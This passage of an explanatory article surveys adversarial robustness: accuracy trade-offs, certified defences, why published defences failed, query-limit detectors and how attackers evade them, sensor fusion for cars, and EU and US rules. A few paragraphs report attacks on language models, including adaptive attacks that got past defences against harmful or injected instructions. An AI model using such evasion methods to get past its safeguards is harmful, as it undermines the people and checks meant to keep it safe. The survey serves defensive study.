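| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best model | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best model | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best CIFAR-10 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first.

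The best robust models in this table seem to lose almost no ordinary accuracy because they are larger than the ordinary models beside them, and the CIFAR-10 model also learned from 300 million artificial pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models lost 7.6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar design rather than the same one, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

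These figures make it possible to improve on the cost model of Raff and colleagues, which assumed that a robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. Let z be the ordinary accuracy lost and R the robust accuracy. If attacks always fool the ordinary model and all errors cost the same, the two models make equally many errors when the share of attacked inputs is

p = z / (z + R).

For the average robust ImageNet model, z is 8.5 points and R is 46.7%, so attacks would have to make up about 15% of all inputs before the robust model was the better choice. For the average CIFAR-10 model, the figure is about 12%. Few products are attacked that often, although the threshold would be lower if each successful attack did much more harm, as in the earlier example.

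Training a model to resist small calculated changes can also make it less robust to weather such as fog, which carmakers can't ignore. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three older adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training did help on average across all the kinds of corruption in the same collection.

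### More computing power

Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes to predict how much larger models and more data could improve robustness. They estimate that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%. Training a model to match people would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as their best model used. This would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. They conclude that progress needs better training methods and network designs.

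People also seem to level off near 90%. In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about a tenth of all attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. A blurred horse, for example, might now look like something else. Such pictures no longer count as adversarial examples, so a model should not get a perfect score on this benchmark. The best model is about 26 points short of a perfect score but only about 16 points behind people.

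Larger models have done better on ImageNet. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, cite an adversarially trained model with about a billion weights that reached 83.9% ordinary accuracy and 71% robust accuracy at the same limit of 4/255. Its robust accuracy is well above that of the leaderboard's best entry.

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tried adding computing power at a different point, by letting reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, spend longer on each answer. In one test, a version of o1 labelled pictures altered to fool Google's Bard. It got more of them right as it reasoned for longer, without any adversarial training. It also improved on the unaltered versions, so part of the gain came from generally better recognition, which fits the view of attacks as a symptom. But the pictures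 had not been altered to fool o1 itself, so this tested only transfer attacks.

Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero on clear tasks such as arithmetic as the model reasoned for longer. But when the task was to refuse requests for harmful information, an attacking program kept finding wordings that did not clearly break the rules, however long the model reasoned. Content moderation has the same difficulty, because people often disagree about whether a post is abusive.

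*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, including against white-box attacks on images, so it supplements adversarial training more than it replaces it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models less robust when the attacker could see the intermediate steps. Longer reasoning also takes time, which is a problem for a car because it travels 13 metres a second at 30 mph.

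### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a given picture. For a linear classifier the proof takes one line. If the score is s and the threshold is T, the answer is safe whenever

s − ε · Σ|w_i| > T,

because the left side is the lowest score that any allowed change can produce. In a deep network, software can calculate the range of possible values at each layer in turn. These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the software may fail to prove that a picture is safe even when it is.

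Developers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, but this makes it much less accurate. One certified CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is provably robust on 32.24% of the test pictures. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so all but 0.4% of the pictures were either proven safe or misclassified under attack. But the model got only 44.73% of unaltered pictures right, less than half the figure for an ordinary classifier.

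Randomised smoothing is a certified method that works with larger networks. The software adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a share q of the votes, with q above one half, no change smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

in Euclidean distance can alter the result, where σ is the strength of the noise. This is the same distance that Ford and colleagues' flat-boundary formula gave, but for the smoothed model it is a guarantee and needs no flat boundary. In practice the developer estimates q from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, and each answer requires many runs of the model.

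With σ = 0.1 and 99% of the votes, the guaranteed distance is 0.23. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 12.2, more than 50 times as far. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the picture harder to recognise.

A proof of robustness covers only the kind and size of change it specifies. A guarantee about faint changes to a whole picture does not cover a sticker, a rotation or a re-filmed screen. The proof shows that the model's answer will stay the same under the specified changes, but that answer may still be wrong.

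### Why so many defences failed

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini, wrote in 2022 that hundreds of defences had been proposed but only a handful had held up. The main reason is that a weak attack can miss existing adversarial examples, which makes the model look robust.

Many defences made a model's errors harder to find but did not remove them. Suppose that a developer rounds a model's score to the nearest whole number. A tiny change to one pixel then usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient gives an attack no direction to follow. The pictures that fool the model still exist, and an adaptive attacker, who knows about the rounding, can find them by calculating the direction from the unrounded score or by preparing the change on a similar model.

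On RobustBench, one defence scored 71.28% under the standard attacks, but only 64.20% once testers added changes prepared on the model it was built from. Another seemed to hold the record with 75.28% until an attack adapted to it lowered its score to 73.10%, just below the present leader. To limit such overestimates, Croce and colleagues generally accept only models without random steps and with usable gradients.

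Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a check on the attacks used to test defences. They slightly modify the defended model so that every test picture is certain to have an adversarial example, then run the attack again. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to show anything about the original model. The original tests of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this check.

Testers also make mistakes that make a defence look weaker than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-examined an attack that had reportedly cut a defence's accuracy to nearly zero. The attack had changed the pictures by far more than the agreed limit, enough for people to see the changes.

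Evaluating defences has not become easier with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences against harmful or injected instructions, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. For most of these defences, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The medical defences that Levy and colleagues rebuilt failed in a similar way. Zaremba and colleagues quote Carlini as saying in 2024 that the field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere".

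### Should the model have to resist everything alone?

Seven years after leading the stop-sign experiment, Eykholt questioned how researchers judge defences. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that they assume the attacker has free access to the model and ignore every protection around it. Under these assumptions, a new defence has to be nearly perfect and sit inside the model. All 31 defences against altered inputs in a widely used IBM software library either changed the model or filtered its input.

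The main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, hides one forbidden request among others that look normal. In the version with partial knowledge, the attacker knows about 30% of a week's requests, or roughly 24,700, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 in a week. Someone in the IT department might know more, but could probably bypass the software altogether.

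In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues also call for looking at the whole system, based on their experience testing a widely used software product.

This argument is convincing for a service that can watch its users, but an attacker who has bought a car or a copy of the software can prepare the attack in private. Protections outside the model also need thorough testing, because an attacker can study them just as they can study those inside it.

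### Limits on queries

Eykholt and colleagues tested a protection of this kind that looks for the many nearly identical pictures an attacker has to submit while improving one step by step. Ordinary users rarely submit such pictures. They first ran 100 white-box and 100 black-box attacks on each of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and every attack eventually succeeded. They then added Blacklight, a detector that compares each new picture with the last 50 and raises an alarm if two are too similar.

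| Classifier | White-box attacks that still succeeded | Black-box attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Adversarially trained | 7 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

The detector worked better with the robust classifier because the attacks needed more attempts. A modest improvement in the model can therefore be more useful in a system that detects repeated attempts than one would expect from the benchmark figures.

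An attacker can respond by submitting harmless pictures between attempts. With 35 in each gap, the white-box attack succeeded 25 times instead of seven, and Eykholt and colleagues say it almost always succeeded with longer gaps. This takes time and money, and an attacker who guesses wrong about the detector's memory can still set off the alarm. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts. The service then has to compare pictures from all its users, which risks more false alarms.

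Query limits do nothing against a transfer attack that works the first time.

### Checking one sensor against another

Carmakers can check the camera against radar or lidar. How much this helps depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose one attack fools the camera 80% of the time, another fools the lidar 10% of the time, and the two attacks succeed independently. The table gives the attacker's chance of success under two simple rules.

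| The car accepts an object if | Hiding a real object | Creating a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects it | 8% | 82% |
| Both sensors detect it | 82% | 8% |

Neither rule protects against both kinds of attack. Real systems weigh the sensors' confidence instead, but they still trade missed objects against false alarms. Some production cars make a similar trade-off by storing the signs they detect, which makes signs harder to hide but easier to fake.

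In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicles' perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) found that researchers often recommend combining sensors as a defence without testing whether it would stop the attack they describe. Only seven of the studies tested attacks on systems that combine sensors. Some of these attacks got past the combined system by manipulating a single sensor, while others used one object to interfere with camera, lidar and radar at once. Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests.

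Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack in which false camera and lidar signals both show a pedestrian who isn't there. They did this by editing the recorded data, without building any hardware. They acknowledge that scattered light, overloaded sensors and the filters on car cameras could all weaken a real attack, so the simulation shows a possible flaw in the logic but doesn't estimate the risk on the road.

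Another reason for caution is that a driving system's other sensors may not make up for disturbed cameras. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the cameras of two simulated driving systems. The driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences, fell by up to 99%. The systems had learned to depend on the cameras. The test used a single route of about 1.1 kilometres, and two of the three attacks imitated physical interference with the camera, not altered objects.

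### Consistency over time and with maps

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that compares overlapping views from three cameras with each other and with the previous set of views. If an object appears in only one camera, or for a single frame, something is probably wrong. The car could then raise an alarm or stop safely.

This kind of check suits attacks on the camera or its data. A sticker on a real sign is harder to detect because every camera records it and it moves naturally from frame to frame. The detector also learned from examples of the three attacks in the study, and a new kind of attack might not resemble them.

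If a map records a STOP sign at a junction, the car can slow down even when the camera misses the sign. The map helps less with false signs, because the car must still obey new and temporary signs that the map does not show. To use the map, the car also has to know where it is, and Khan and colleagues' review includes attacks on satellite positioning.

### Retraining, human review and signed files

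Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining, which also lets a company train its model on the attacks it has found, as in the TaeBench experiment. But the company can train only on attacks it knows about. Zaremba and colleagues compare this process for language models to "whack-a-mole".

Human reviewers can check a random sample of inputs to estimate how common attacks could be, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If they check n inputs and find no attack, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 3/n of all inputs, or 0.1% after 3,000 checks. This holds only if reviewers would recognise an attack, which is doubtful for borderline or realistically altered scans.

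Digital signatures depend on trusting the device that made the file. They suit medical scans, but they do not help a platform whose users create their own uploads, or a car that photographs a road sign altered with stickers.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs. Developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not require adversarial training, so a developer can rely partly on protections outside the model.

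As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment under EU law. Content filters are not on its list of high-risk uses. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval law, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly. However, the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the requirements for listed high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026, and those for regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

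UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle, and watch for attacks after the cars are sold. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. It does not mention altered road signs or adversarial examples, so the manufacturer decides how seriously to treat them in its risk assessment.

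In the United States, makers of connected medical devices must by law give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 on devices that use AI lists inputs altered to deceive a model among the threats makers should consider, and recommends that they describe their protections when they apply for approval. Such guidance is not binding, and this draft sets no minimum level of resistance to altered images.
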